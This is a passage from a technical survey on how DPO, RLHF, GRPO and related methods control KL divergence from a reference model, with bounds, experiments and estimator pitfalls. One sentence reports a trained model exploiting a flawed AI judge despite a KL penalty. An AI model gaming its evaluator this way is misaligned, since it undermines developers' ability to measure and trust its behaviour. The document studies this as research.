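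The conversion requires a limit on how sensitive the model is to its weights. Let g be the largest gradient norm of any single token's log-probability, over every context and all the weights that the run passes through. If responses have at most ℓ tokens, moving the weights by a distance m changes the log-probability of a response by at most gℓm. The DPO gradient on a pair is β, times a weight of at most 1, times the difference between the gradients of two log-probabilities, so its norm is at most 2βgℓ. After T steps of plain gradient descent with learning rate η, the weights have moved by at most 2ηTβgℓ. It follows that

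KL(π‖π_ref) ≤ 2ηTβg²ℓ²

Two papers contain related pieces of this argument. *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization* (2025) bounds the size of the DPO gradient for each prompt, and this bound also grows with β and response length. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that the log-ratio between two policies is at most a constant times the distance between their parameters, but it studies a different problem, inferring rewards from demonstrated behaviour.

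For a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, 1,000 steps, β = 0.1 and 53 tokens, the bound is 56 nats if g is 10 and about 5,600 nats if g is 100. A developer knows every quantity in the formula except g. Sampling gives typical gradient norms, but the proof requires the largest norm over all contexts. The usual way to bound that norm for a deep network is to multiply together limits for each layer, which tends to give an enormous number.

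The bound also rises with β, because a larger β makes each gradient step larger, whereas R/β falls. The bound is larger still with the optimiser Adam, which can move every weight by roughly the learning rate at each step, however small the gradient is. For a model with seven billion weights, 1,000 such steps could cover a distance of 84. With g = 10, the bound would then be about 44,000 nats, some 60 times the bound from the token floor.

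These figures are so high because they assume that every step points in the same direction and that this direction changes some response as much as possible. For small movements, *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* uses a much better estimate:

KL(π_θ‖π_ref) ≈ ½(θ − θ₀)ᵀF(θ − θ₀)

F is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly a parameter change in each direction affects the probabilities of the responses that the reference policy gives. A developer can estimate this expression from samples, but it is an approximation. Turning it into a guarantee would require a limit on the third derivatives of the network's log-probabilities, and nobody has one for a large model.

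### What a developer can verify

A limited search of papers from June 2025 onwards found no theorem that bounds the reverse KL of ordinary DPO using quantities that a developer can check. The nearest result is from Yang and colleagues, who describe their guarantee as "verifiable from training diagnostics alone". If the training loss is only slightly above the best loss that the policy class can achieve, the guarantee limits the average squared error in the log-odds of the training pairs, and this limit doesn't grow with the number of pairs. But a developer would have to estimate that best loss. The guarantee also applies to their modified method rather than ordinary DPO, and it doesn't constrain responses outside the training pairs.

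The table lists the bounds on reverse KL from this section, along with the R/β bound from the case for yes.

| Assumption | Bound on reverse KL (nats) | Can a developer verify it? |
|---|---|---|
| Every token has a reference probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and responses have at most 53 tokens | 732 | Yes, but the bound holds for any training method |
| Global coverage with constant C | log C | Only through the floor, which gives 732 again |
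| Global coverage, and implicit rewards with average squared error ε | (R + C√(2ε))/β | No |
| Implicit rewards differ by at most V | V/β | Only on sampled responses, unless the algorithm enforces it |
| Log-linear policy with weights of length at most B | The smaller of 4B and 2B² | Yes, but most language-model training falls outside this family |
| The class contains π*, preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, data are unlimited and link every response, and training finds the minimum | R/β | No |
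| The data compare every two responses, and the loss on unlimited data is at most log 2 | The largest log(2)/(β·w·u) | No |
| T steps of gradient descent at learning rate η, with token gradients of at most g | 2ηTβg²ℓ² | All except g |

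## How far DPO-trained models move in practice

Developers can't use the bounds in the last section to predict how far an ordinary DPO run will move a language model, so they have to measure it. Researchers have reported reverse KL divergences from a fraction of a nat to about 70 nats. The divergence depends on the learning rate, the length of training and the model, as well as on β. The direct measurements below date from 2024 and used models that were small even then, so they are better evidence of how divergence behaves than of how large it would be in a current model.

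### Divergence after one pass over the data

Song and colleagues trained two Pythia models on TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts with pairs of competing summaries. They set β to 0.05 and made one pass over about 93,000 pairs, with 64 pairs per step and a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶. They used LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead of the full weights. They then estimated reverse KL on a validation set of 6,450 posts, with summaries of at most 53 tokens. For comparison, they trained the same models with an extra penalty on reverse KL, computed from the model's own samples. The table gives averages over three runs, with standard deviations in brackets.

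| Model | Training | Reverse KL (nats) | Win rate, judged by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | DPO | 44.9 (1.3) | 42.2% |
| Pythia 1.4B | DPO with KL penalty | 27.1 (2.3) | 46.4% |
| Pythia 2.8B | DPO | 69.0 (3.1) | 44.4% |
| Pythia 2.8B | DPO with KL penalty | 49.0 (4.2) | 50.5% |

Both divergences are large, at several times the RLHF targets of 3 to 12 nats mentioned earlier. For the smaller model, 44.9 nats over 53 tokens is 0.85 nats per token, so the tokens it generated were typically 2.3 times as likely under the trained model as under the reference model. For the larger model, the factor is 3.7.

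The table also suggests that the DPO models had not reached the ideal optimum π*. The models trained with the penalty had a higher win rate, a lower divergence and higher scores from a separately trained reward model. To the extent that these scores reflect true reward, the penalised models do better on both terms of the RLHF objective, so the DPO models can't maximise it, whatever the value of β.

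The measurements don't contradict the bound on π*. At β = 0.05, π* can be 44.9 nats from the reference model only if its average reward is at least 2.2 higher, a difference that corresponds to a 90% preference. For 69.0 nats, the gain would have to be at least 3.4, which corresponds to a 97% preference. Gains this large are hard to achieve but possible, and nobody knows the true rewards.

Song and colleagues also trained the 2.8B model for five passes and tracked its divergence from the reference on 300 validation posts. They report that the KL penalty better prevented the further deviation caused by overfitting, although in theory both methods regularise the model towards the reference.

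Estimates from samples can miss rare responses. Suppose a trained model gives a certain response once in 10,000 answers, while the reference model gives it with probability e⁻³⁰⁰. This response adds only 0.03 nats to the reverse KL, and a sample of 6,450 answers has about a 52% chance of missing it. A small measured divergence therefore can't rule out rare but harmful responses, and neither can a small true divergence.

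### Why DPO resists movement at first

The best argument that DPO regularises a model concerns the early part of training. It rests on the approximation of the loss from Tang and colleagues that appeared in the case for yes, log 2 − βρ/2 + β²ρ²/8, where ρ is the gap between the two log-ratios. Completing the square gives

−log σ(βρ) ≈ (β²/8)·(ρ − 2/β)² + constant

This has the same form as the IPO loss, which has a finite target. Near the start of training, DPO therefore behaves as if it had a target gap of 2/β, or 20 nats at β = 0.1, even when every pair has only one label.

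The approximation is good up to a gap of about 1/β. At β = 0.1 and a gap of 10 nats, the slope of the approximate loss is within 8% of the true slope. At 20 nats, the approximate loss is flat, but the true loss still has about a quarter of its initial slope and continues to widen the gap.

When preferences are moderate, DPO can minimise its loss without leaving the region where the approximation works. If people choose the better response 73% of the time, the approximate loss is lowest at a gap of 9.2 nats and the true loss at 9.9. If they choose it 99% of the time, the approximate loss is lowest at 19.6 nats and the true loss at 46. The local argument therefore gets weaker as people agree more about which response is better.

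The early pull back towards the reference is also weak at the usual settings. The push towards the preferred response is proportional to β/2 and the pull is proportional to β²ρ/4, so the pull is βρ/2 times as strong as the push. For a gap ρ of 1 nat, that is 5% at β = 0.1 and 50% at β = 1.

A more serious limitation is that the pull acts on the gap between two responses in the dataset, whereas reverse KL averages over the model's own responses. Tang and colleagues fine-tuned a T5 language model with 700 million parameters to write summaries, and recorded the reverse KL and the squared term (½ρ² averaged over the dataset) during training. Both stayed small and rose together when β was large, but when β was small, the squared term grew quickly and was much more loosely related to KL.

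Even where the two were well correlated, KL was much larger. It rose from about 0.3 to 32 nats, while the squared term rose from about 0.03 to 3.2. Tang and colleagues describe this as an order of magnitude more variation in KL, which is true of the absolute change, but both quantities grew by a factor of about 100. Their relative size is more informative. If the pairs had come from the model in training, the squared term would equal the variance of the log-ratio, which is about twice the KL for small movements. In the experiment, the squared term was about a tenth of the KL. Measured on the dataset's responses, the model therefore seemed to have moved about twenty times less than its own responses showed.

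These figures come from runs with IPO's squared loss. Tang and colleagues found a similar pattern for the other losses they tried, though KL varied slightly more with DPO's logistic loss. They conclude that controlling KL through a fixed dataset is possible but probably harder than controlling it directly.

### What β changes, and what it leaves open

Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024), in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, varied β while holding the data and the rest of the training recipe fixed. They used two instruction-following models with 7 billion parameters, one based on Mistral and one (Tulu 2) based on Llama 2. They trained each for up to three passes over UltraFeedback, a set of 64,000 pairs scored by GPT-4, and kept the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss.

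The table shows each model's score on AlpacaEval 2, with GPT-4 as the judge, and how often the model gave the preferred response in a held-out pair a higher probability than the rejected one. The second measure is a rough indicator of movement, because the starting models usually gave the rejected response the higher probability, and DPO has to change the odds to reverse that order.

| β | Mistral: score | Tulu 2: score | Mistral: preferred response more probable | Tulu 2: preferred response more probable |
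|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 7.6 | 8.5 | 43.5% | 43.9% |
| 0.1 | 14.0 | 9.4 | 49.5% | 46.2% |
| 0.05 | 13.3 | 10.0 | 51.3% | 48.3% |
| 0.02 | 16.1 | 10.5 | 54.4% | 53.6% |
| 0.01 | 16.3 | 7.9 | 60.5% | 60.5% |
| 0.005 | 12.4 | Degenerate output | 70.4% | 68.0% |

Each reduction in β in the table moved both models further from their reference models. Quality improved at first and then fell. The fall was abrupt for Tulu 2, whose score dropped when β went from 0.02 to 0.01 and whose output broke down at 0.005. The best β for Mistral was too small for Tulu 2, so a value that works for one model may not work for another.

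The accuracy of the implicit rewards hardly changed between β = 0.1 and β = 0.005. They ranked 72% to 78% of held-out pairs correctly. A developer who watched only this accuracy would not notice that the models were moving much further from their starting points.

Tang and colleagues tried a much wider range of β, from 0.01 to 100, and evaluated each model every 2,000 steps up to 20,000. At β = 0.01, DPO readily reached a large divergence and quality suffered, while at β = 100 the model stayed so close to the reference that it improved little. Between these extremes, the curves for neighbouring values of β joined almost seamlessly. A developer could reach the same divergence with a smaller β and fewer steps, or with a larger β and more steps.

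The divergence kept changing during training, and β mainly affected how far the model had moved by a given step. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that β sets the divergence. If training reached the minimiser of the loss, and that minimiser depended on β as intended, the divergence would settle at a different level for each β.

Yamamoto and Kawahara's experiments, described in the case for yes, showed that the learning rate matters in a similar way. They note that the total change in the weights is roughly proportional to the learning rate times the number of steps. At their highest learning rate, models trained with every loss they tried, including IPO's, lost accuracy late in training. IPO sets a finite target for the gap, but that was evidently not enough to prevent the decline.

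Lee, Han and colleagues (2025), in *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization*, argue that a single fixed β is unlikely to suit every preference pair, and adjust it for each pair during training. To estimate what a slightly different β would produce, they treat the current model as the optimum for the current β. Tang and colleagues' results suggest that this can only be a rough approximation, since the model's divergence from the reference changes during a run even when β is fixed.

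### When more divergence makes a model worse

Overoptimisation is the decline in true quality as optimising an imperfect reward moves a policy further from its reference. Researchers first studied it in RLHF, but it also occurs in DPO, even though DPO uses no separate reward model.

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on TL;DR, using DPO, IPO and SLiC with seven values of β for each method. They made one pass over 92,000 pairs, with 128 pairs per step and a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷. They estimated KL and quality on 256 held-out prompts, using GPT-4 to judge quality by comparing the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

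For all three methods, the win rate rose with divergence and then fell. With a small β, the 6.9B models did best after only a quarter of the data. Over the rest of the pass, their divergence kept increasing and their quality declined. The same team saw similar curves for DPO and SLiC with Google's Gemma 2 2B on a different dataset of human preferences.

To summarise the curves, they borrowed a formula that Gao, Schulman and Hilton had fitted to RLHF:

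quality ≈ d·(a − b·log d), where d = √KL(π‖π_ref)

The constants a and b depend on the model and the data. Quality peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1) and then declines. The formula had half the error of a quadratic curve in KL, but a quadratic curve in d fitted about as well as the formula. These results therefore support a rise and fall in quality, but don't establish this particular formula.

The team also found that β clearly affected the final divergence. IPO generally ended closer to the reference than DPO at the same β, as Azar and colleagues' argument implies. The 6.9B model showed little or no overoptimisation with IPO.

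In a more controlled test, Tang and colleagues trained a preference model with 11 billion parameters and used it both to relabel the whole summarisation dataset and to judge the results. Quality still rose and then fell as divergence grew, so overoptimisation in DPO does not require a mismatch between the labels and the judge. Every loss reached a similar best quality at a similar KL, but at different values of β. In one comparison, the squared loss did best at β of about 1 and the logistic loss at about 10.

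These experiments show that divergence and quality are related, but not that divergence causes the decline in quality. Longer training increases both divergence and overfitting to the labels. Response length may also be a factor, because preference data often favour longer responses. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues found that response length explained more of the variation in log-ratios for the 1B model than for larger ones. But when they added a length correction to the 2.8B model's training, overoptimisation persisted and may have worsened.

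In the same study, two numbers that developers can read off during training, the DPO loss and the accuracy of the implicit rewards, had little relation to the win rate for DPO. A developer who wants to stop training before quality declines therefore has to generate responses and evaluate them.

The effect of model size is unclear. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues found that the 1B model reached much higher divergences than the larger ones under the same settings. Song and colleagues found the opposite trend, with the 2.8B model diverging more than the 1.4B model. Both teams used Pythia models and TL;DR, but they differed in the optimiser, the learning rate, the number of steps and the maximum summary length, and Song and colleagues used LoRA. Either trend could easily depend on these choices.

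### Likelihood displacement

In many DPO runs, the preferred and rejected responses both become less likely, which researchers call likelihood displacement. Several groups reported it in 2024, including Pal, Karkhanis and colleagues. It happens because the network shares its weights between responses, even though each DPO step is meant to raise the log-probability of the preferred response.

Let g_w and g_l be the gradients of the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses. A small step of gradient descent on one pair moves the weights in the direction g_w − g_l. To a first approximation, the two log-probabilities then change in proportion to

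preferred: ‖g_w‖² − g_w·g_l

rejected: g_w·g_l − ‖g_l‖²

Two answers to the same prompt often share words and structure, so their gradients overlap. If they did not, the product g_w·g_l would be zero, and the preferred response would become more likely. Suppose g_w has length 1, g_l has length 2, and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.8. The product is then 1.6, and the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses change in proportion to −0.6 and −2.4. The preferred response becomes less likely, but the gap widens by 1.8 on the same scale, so the loss falls. Displacement can therefore begin at the first step, without overfitting.

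Displacement is not always harmful. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues used the average fall in the log-probability of preferred responses as an estimate of forward KL, by the argument described earlier, and plotted it against the win rate. As the preferred responses became less likely, quality again rose and then fell. They suggest that some decline in log-probability is necessary for improvement.

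Whether displacement is harmful depends on which responses gain the lost probability. A language model has too many possible responses to list, so the same team built a miniature version that chose one of three actions at each of three steps, giving only 27 possible sequences. They first trained a small recurrent network on three of the sequences, then applied DPO with a single preference between two of those three.

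Both sequences in the pair tended to lose probability, and a few sequences outside the pair gained much of it. This happened at β = 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5, and with IPO and SLiC as well as DPO. One of the sequences outside the pair was in the initial training data, so some of this probability may have gone to behaviour that was already likely under the reference policy.

The outcome also varied between runs with the same β. In one DPO run at β = 0.1, the preferred sequence seemed to keep much of its probability, but three repetitions gave noisy, differing results. The team takes this as a sign that the loss has many solutions, which assign different amounts of probability to sequences outside the data.

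Liu and colleagues studied the same question in a real language model, Mistral, by comparing each token's log-probability before and after DPO. Training generally lowered token probabilities, but a small share of tokens changed far more than the rest. A smaller β increased the share of tokens with large changes. Liu and colleagues suspect that these extreme changes make the model unstable and eventually cause its output to degenerate.

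### A comparison with GRPO in 2026

*Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (Stylianou, Martinez Nuevo and colleagues, September 2026) compared DPO with GRPO at four penalty strengths. GRPO is a reinforcement learning method that samples a group of responses to each prompt and reinforces those with above-average rewards. The models, versions of Qwen2.5 with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, had to turn a request such as "make it warmer" into two numbers that control a loudspeaker.

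The study measured stability by how often a model's output had the required format, a pair of coordinates in square brackets, for requests unlike those in training. It did not use KL for this purpose.

| β | DPO, 0.5B | DPO, 1.5B | GRPO, 0.5B | GRPO, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 47% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 81% | 69% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 98% | 10% | 94% | 100% |

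Stylianou and colleagues interpret the failures at low β as drift. They argue that DPO compares only the two responses in each pair, and that the probabilities of all other outputs change without supervision. GRPO, by contrast, gives an invalid output the lowest possible reward as soon as the model produces one.

The first row casts doubt on this interpretation of the table. At β = 0, the DPO loss is log 2 for any model, so its gradient is zero and training should leave the model unchanged. If the code used the loss printed in the paper, 0% is the success rate of the untrained models. (They scored 54% and 100% in a separate test, but with a much more detailed prompt.) The successes at β = 0.5 would then be a result of DPO training, and the 10% at β = 1 might mean that the larger model had stayed too close to its starting point. Stylianou and colleagues suggest that a very large β can hold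 a model back.

The GRPO columns don't measure control of divergence either. The reward for valid output explains why GRPO kept the format, since it did so even at β = 0, where it has no KL penalty.

A second experiment in the same paper is a cleaner test, because the starting models had already learned the format. Stylianou and colleagues took models trained with GRPO and applied DPO at β = 1, using each starting model as its own reference. The rejected responses included malformed outputs, so the data discouraged at least some format errors. Seven of the starting models had a success rate of 100%. After DPO, five of them still did, but one 0.5B model had fallen to 74% and one 1.5B model to 78%. The most successful 1.5B configuration stayed at 100% in four further runs with different random seeds. All these runs used the same β, but they differed in the starting model and in the preference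 pairs built from its outputs.

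## How RLHF controls divergence, and how strong its guarantee is

In RLHF, the model writes new responses throughout training, and the optimiser penalises each one in proportion to its log-ratio. In the usual implementation, as described in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the optimiser subtracts β times each token's log-ratio from the reward at that token, and adds the reward model's score for the whole response at the end. The token log-ratios add up to the log-ratio of the response, so the average penalty per response is β times the reverse KL.

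### The pull towards the reference policy

Write ℓ(y) for the log-ratio of a response y. Reverse KL is the sum of π(y)·ℓ(y) over all responses. A change in the model's weights alters both how often each response occurs and its log-ratio, so the gradient has two parts:

∇KL(π‖π_ref) = Σ π(y)·ℓ(y)·∇log π(y) + Σ π(y)·∇log π(y)

The second sum is the gradient of the total probability. That total is always one, so the sum is zero. Since π_ref is fixed, ∇ℓ equals ∇log π, and the first sum becomes

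∇KL(π‖π_ref) = the average of ∇(½ℓ(y)²) over responses from π

The gradient here applies to ½ℓ² for each response, with the sampled responses held fixed. Tang and colleagues use this identity to compare RLHF with DPO. (They write it with the gap ρ between two responses in place of ℓ. For two independent responses from π, that version gives twice the KL gradient, which has the same direction.)

Both methods therefore shrink a squared penalty, at least near the start of training, but RLHF does so on responses that the model currently gives and DPO on responses in the dataset. In the earlier example, the policy gives y₁ and y₂ a probability of 0.05 each and y₃ 0.9, while π_ref(y₃) is 10⁻¹² and the data compare only y₁ with y₂. DPO's gap is zero, so DPO does not move this policy back towards the reference. In RLHF, 90% of the samples are y₃, each with a log-ratio of 27.5 nats. At β = 0.1, training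 lowers the probability of y₃ unless the reward model scores it about 3 points higher than the other two.

On-policy samples reveal little about responses that the model has stopped giving. *ARMOR* (2026) points out that a model can collapse onto a few responses without a high penalty if the reference policy also gives them. For example, the policy in the first section that drops B has a reverse KL of 0.7 nats but a forward KL of 22.3 nats.

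### A bound of 2R′/β

Song and colleagues prove that if every score from the reward model lies between −R′ and R′, the policy that maximises the RLHF objective satisfies

KL(π‖π_ref) ≤ 2R′/β

This is the R/β bound from the case for yes, applied to the learned reward, whose range is at most 2R′. It requires no assumptions about people's preferences or the data, and holds even if the reward model is badly wrong.

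The bound can also be very loose. With R′ = 5 and β = 0.05, it is 200 nats. Over a 53-token summary that is 3.8 nats per token, which allows each token to be typically 43 times as likely as under the reference policy. The DPO models that Song and colleagues trained at the same β had measured divergences of 45 and 69 nats, so the bound would have allowed both.

The bound does survive imperfect optimisation. The proof of the R/β bound compares a policy's score only with that of the reference policy, so any policy that scores at least as well satisfies

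KL(π‖π_ref) ≤ (average learned reward under π − average learned reward under π_ref)/β

The right-hand side is at most 2R′/β. The guarantee holds whether or not training has found the objective's maximum. If the policy scores δ below the reference policy on that objective, the bound rises by δ/β. The bound is tighter when the reward gain is small. For example, a run that raises the average reward by 2 points at β = 0.05 has moved at most 40 nats from the reference policy.

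DPO has no comparable guarantee. The corresponding condition is that the loss is no higher than at the start of training. In an example in the section on assumptions, that condition limited the divergence only to about 10²⁰ nats, because the DPO loss gives so little weight to rare pairs.

Song and colleagues also use their bound to prove that RLHF comes close to the best possible score if the reward model is accurate on average over responses from π_ref and local coverage holds. Local coverage restricts only policies within 2R′/β of the reference. DPO needs global coverage, so they conclude that RLHF has the stronger guarantee. However, the two conditions are almost the same at 200 nats, where the local coverage constant in the 53-token example is about a quarter of the global one.

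### Is it fair to assume a bounded reward?

Song and colleagues acknowledge that their counterexample to DPO also defeats RLHF if rewards are unbounded. As the learned reward of y₃ goes to infinity, RLHF gives y₃ all the probability and reverse KL is unbounded. They rule out infinite rewards for RLHF as unrealistic, but don't make the matching assumption for DPO. If they did, DPO would have the same kind of bound, V/β, where V is the range of its implicit rewards. The separation between the two methods therefore comes partly from the assumptions.

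The difference in assumptions has a practical basis, though. A reward model outputs one number per response, and a developer can clip that number to between −5 and 5 in one line of code, which limits the reward for every possible response. DPO's implicit reward is β times a sum of token log-ratios, which can grow with the length of the response. In the 53-token example, it can reach 37 at β = 0.05, and it has no lower limit unless the trained model also has a minimum probability for each token.

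If the developer doesn't clip the reward, there is much less reason to treat RLHF and DPO differently. A neural reward model gives finite scores to responses of limited length, but a softmax policy also has finite log-ratios to the reference model, and neither fact gives a useful bound on divergence.

Song and colleagues also mention normalising rewards, which can weaken the guarantee. *f-GRPO & Beyond* (Haldar, Mei and colleagues, 2026) gives the objective of GRPO, the group-based method from the previous section, which subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Suppose 15 of 16 responses are correct and earn a reward of 1, while the other earns 0. The standard deviation is 0.24, so dividing by it makes the reward gap between correct and incorrect responses about four times larger, and the KL penalty counts for about a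 quarter as much relative to the reward. The normalised reward also changes with the policy, whereas the bound assumes a fixed reward.

A reward model can make serious errors even when its rewards are strictly limited. If they are clipped to between −5 and 5, the model can still overrate y₃ by 3 points, enough to cancel the penalty in the example above.

### Targets, constraints and clipping

With the adaptive penalty mentioned in the first section, developers don't have to match β to the scale of the rewards. They choose a target divergence, such as 6 nats, and the training code raises β slightly when the measured divergence is above the target and lowers it slightly when it is below. This feedback doesn't prove in advance that the divergence will stay near the target. The divergence can overshoot before β has risen enough to reduce it, and the measurement can miss rare responses.

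Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO), the predecessor of PPO, uses a hard constraint instead of a penalty. But *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL* (Yao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) explains that TRPO limits divergence from the policy that generated the latest batch of responses, not from the original reference policy. TRPO also requires too much computation for large models.

PPO approximates that constraint by clipping. For each sampled token, it computes the ratio of the token's current probability to its probability when the model generated it. Once the ratio leaves a window, for example 0.8 to 1.2, PPO ignores any gradient that would push it further out. The next batch comes from the updated model, and the window moves with it, so small changes can accumulate. If a token's probability grows by 20% per batch, it rises from one in a million to 50% after 72 batches. Changes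 also multiply within a response. If each of 53 tokens becomes 20% more likely, the whole response becomes about 16,000 times as likely in a single batch.

The window is not a strict limit either, because clipping does not pull a token's probability ratio back once it is outside. Yao and colleagues propose a method that does, but it pulls towards the policy that generated the batch, which is also the policy that clipping measures from. PPO therefore needs a separate KL penalty to limit the total distance from π_ref.

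A KL penalty may not measure distance from the original model. In *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), the GRPO baseline penalises divergence from the policy that generated the samples, because the models train from scratch and have no reference model. The recipe in *Scaling Up RL* (2025) penalises divergence from a reference policy but resets that policy during training, because otherwise the penalty comes to dominate the loss and progress slows.

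Such resets loosen the guarantee. Suppose each stage of training reaches its exact optimum for the same reward and β, and that optimum becomes the next reference policy. Each stage then multiplies the probabilities by exp(r/β) and rescales them. After k stages, the policy is proportional to π_ref·exp(k·r/β), which is the optimum for a single stage with a penalty of β/k, so ten stages raise the bound on divergence from the original model tenfold.

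### Best-of-n sampling

One alternative to RLHF has an explicit bound that does not depend on the rewards at all. In best-of-n sampling, the developer draws n responses from the reference policy, scores them with a reward model and keeps the best. Then

KL ≤ log n − (n − 1)/n

To derive this, let u be the share of the reference policy's responses that rank below a given response by reward. Under the reference policy, u is uniform between 0 and 1. For the best of n draws, u has density n·u^(n−1), so the log-ratio relative to the reference policy is log n + (n − 1)·log u. The average of log u under this density is −1/n, which gives the formula. The formula is exact when each response is so unlikely that draws almost never coincide, and an upper bound otherwise.

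The bound is 1.8 nats at n = 16 and 5.9 nats at n = 1,000. Reaching 12 nats, the top of the range that Rafailov and colleagues targeted, would take about 440,000 draws per answer. Best-of-n also can't make any response more than n times as likely as it is under the reference policy. If the reference policy gives a dangerous response once in a million times, best-of-16 gives it at most 16 times in a million, however highly the reward model scores it.

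The bound on forward KL is looser, at n − 1 − log n, or about 12 nats for n = 16, because best-of-n rarely keeps a low-scoring response. The main drawback of best-of-n is that every answer requires n generations. A developer can train a model to imitate the selected responses, but the bound does not automatically apply to that model.

### When the code penalises something else

RLHF's guarantee assumes that the training code penalises reverse KL. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, show that a common way of implementing the penalty does not do this. They warn that the problem may affect several open-source projects, including the popular training library TRL, and that it appears in the published pseudocode for GRPO.

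The mistake is to estimate the KL from sampled responses and then differentiate the estimate like an ordinary loss. Automatic differentiation treats the samples as fixed, so it misses the weights' effect on how often each response is sampled. The table shows the consequences for three common estimates, where ℓ is again the log-ratio.

| Estimate for one sampled response | Average value | Average gradient when differentiated |
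|---|---|---|
| ℓ | Reverse KL | Zero |
| ℓ + π_ref/π − 1 | Reverse KL | The gradient of forward KL |
| ½ℓ² | Close to reverse KL for small movements | The gradient of reverse KL |

In the first row, differentiation leaves only the sum that vanished in the derivation above, so the penalty adds noise and nothing else. The last row is the on-policy identity. The second estimate is the one in GRPO. (Tang and Munos use "reverse KL" for KL(π_ref‖π), which is forward KL here.)

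Replacing reverse KL with forward KL removes the guarantee. Suppose the reference policy gives A and B a probability of about 0.5 each and C 10⁻²⁰, and only C earns a reward of 1. At β = 0.1, the bound on reverse KL is 10 nats, and the correct optimum gives C about twice in 10¹⁶ responses. With a forward KL penalty, Tang and Munos give the optimum as

π(y) = β·π_ref(y)/(λ − r(y))

where λ is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. This policy gives C 90% of the time, and its reverse KL is 41 nats. Training would probably never reach it, because the model would have to produce C before the optimiser could reinforce it. That protection comes from on-policy sampling and not from the penalty.

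For responses with many tokens, the GRPO version adds up forward KL gradients for single tokens in contexts produced by the trained policy, so it is not the gradient of either divergence. Penalties computed separately for each token also do not account for how an early token changes the divergence of later ones.

These errors matter most when the policy is far from its reference. Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on mathematics problems and found that the GRPO estimate and a correct one gave similar rewards at the same divergence. Models trained by differentiating the plain log-ratio as a loss diverged most for a given reward. They then trained the 8B model to match a 70B model, a reference much further from the starting policy. The correct gradient steadily reduced reverse KL, while the GRPO version made little progress.

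*A Comedy of Estimators* reports a broader test on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Subtracting the plain log-ratio from the reward, as in traditional RLHF, gives the correct gradient. Both this method and the GRPO version trained stably, but this method gave more accurate models. Putting the plain log-ratio in the loss made some runs unstable, and putting the GRPO estimate in the reward led to partial or complete collapse at every β tested.

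Large training runs are often asynchronous, meaning that slightly outdated copies of the model generate the responses. In that case, none of the four arrangements has the correct gradient, although the two stable ones still prevented instability that occurred without a penalty. Better estimators exist for the standard setting, including one in *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (2025) whose average is the correct gradient.

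### Training without a penalty

Many recipes for training reasoning models omit the penalty. They usually also replace the reward model with an automatic check, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct. *DAPO* (2025) argues that the penalty is unnecessary because a model learning long chains of reasoning can diverge significantly from its starting point anyway. A survey, *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), lists Open-Reasoner-Zero, Dr. GRPO, SRPO and MiMo among the other projects that dropped it, and Light-R1 and Logic-RL among those that kept it. The developers of Skywork-OR1 found that the penalty drove the divergence towards zero and that progress on a mathematics benchmark stalled.

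Setting β to zero makes 2R′/β infinite. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the objective then no longer depends on the base model.

Experiments give mixed results on the penalty's practical effect. In *Self-Aligned Reward* (2025), Qwen3-1.7B trained with GRPO reached an average accuracy of 53.4% with the penalty and 54.0% without it. The paper takes the small difference as a sign that the model did not diverge much from its base, but two models can be equally accurate and still give very different responses. In *APO* (2025), which studies models that process images as well as text, reasoning improved faster at first without the penalty, then declined as the gap from the reference model widened. Results on general benchmarks were also worse without it.

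In *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), training collapsed easily without the KL penalty, and a β of 0.0001 prevented this. For rewards between 0 and 1, the theorem's bound at that β is 10,000 nats, which is too loose to explain the benefit. The benefit must come from how the penalty affects training as it proceeds.

A stronger penalty is not always enough. In *ARMOR*, runs continued from the best checkpoint of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with that checkpoint as the reference policy, and reverse KL penalties did not make training both stable and productive. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), penalties of up to 0.1 did not prevent a model from exploiting a flawed AI judge.

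### Does on-policy training stay close by itself?

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, argue that on-policy training tends to find solutions close to the original model even without a penalty. Their theory covers rewards that are either 0 or 1. Suppose the reference policy answers a prompt correctly with probability p. Of all the policies that always answer correctly, the closest in reverse KL is the reference policy restricted to its correct responses. Each correct response becomes 1/p times as likely, so

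KL(π‖π_ref) = log(1/p)

This is 2.3 nats if the reference policy succeeds 10% of the time and 6.9 nats if it succeeds once in a thousand attempts. The same policy is the limit of the ideal optimum π* as β approaches zero. Since the divergence of π* grows as β falls, it never exceeds log(1/p), however weak the penalty. (Forward KL does go to infinity, because the incorrect responses lose all their probability.)

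With a learned reward, by contrast, as β shrinks to zero the policy approaches one that gives only the highest-scoring response, which the reference policy might almost never give. Dropping the penalty is therefore less risky when the reward is a simple check of correctness.

Shenfeld and colleagues prove that on-policy training without a penalty converges to the closest policy that always succeeds. They assume that if the model can represent two policies, it can also represent any mixture of them, which is not generally true of neural networks. They also treat training as alternating between two idealised steps: restricting the policy to its correct responses, and finding the nearest policy that the model can represent.

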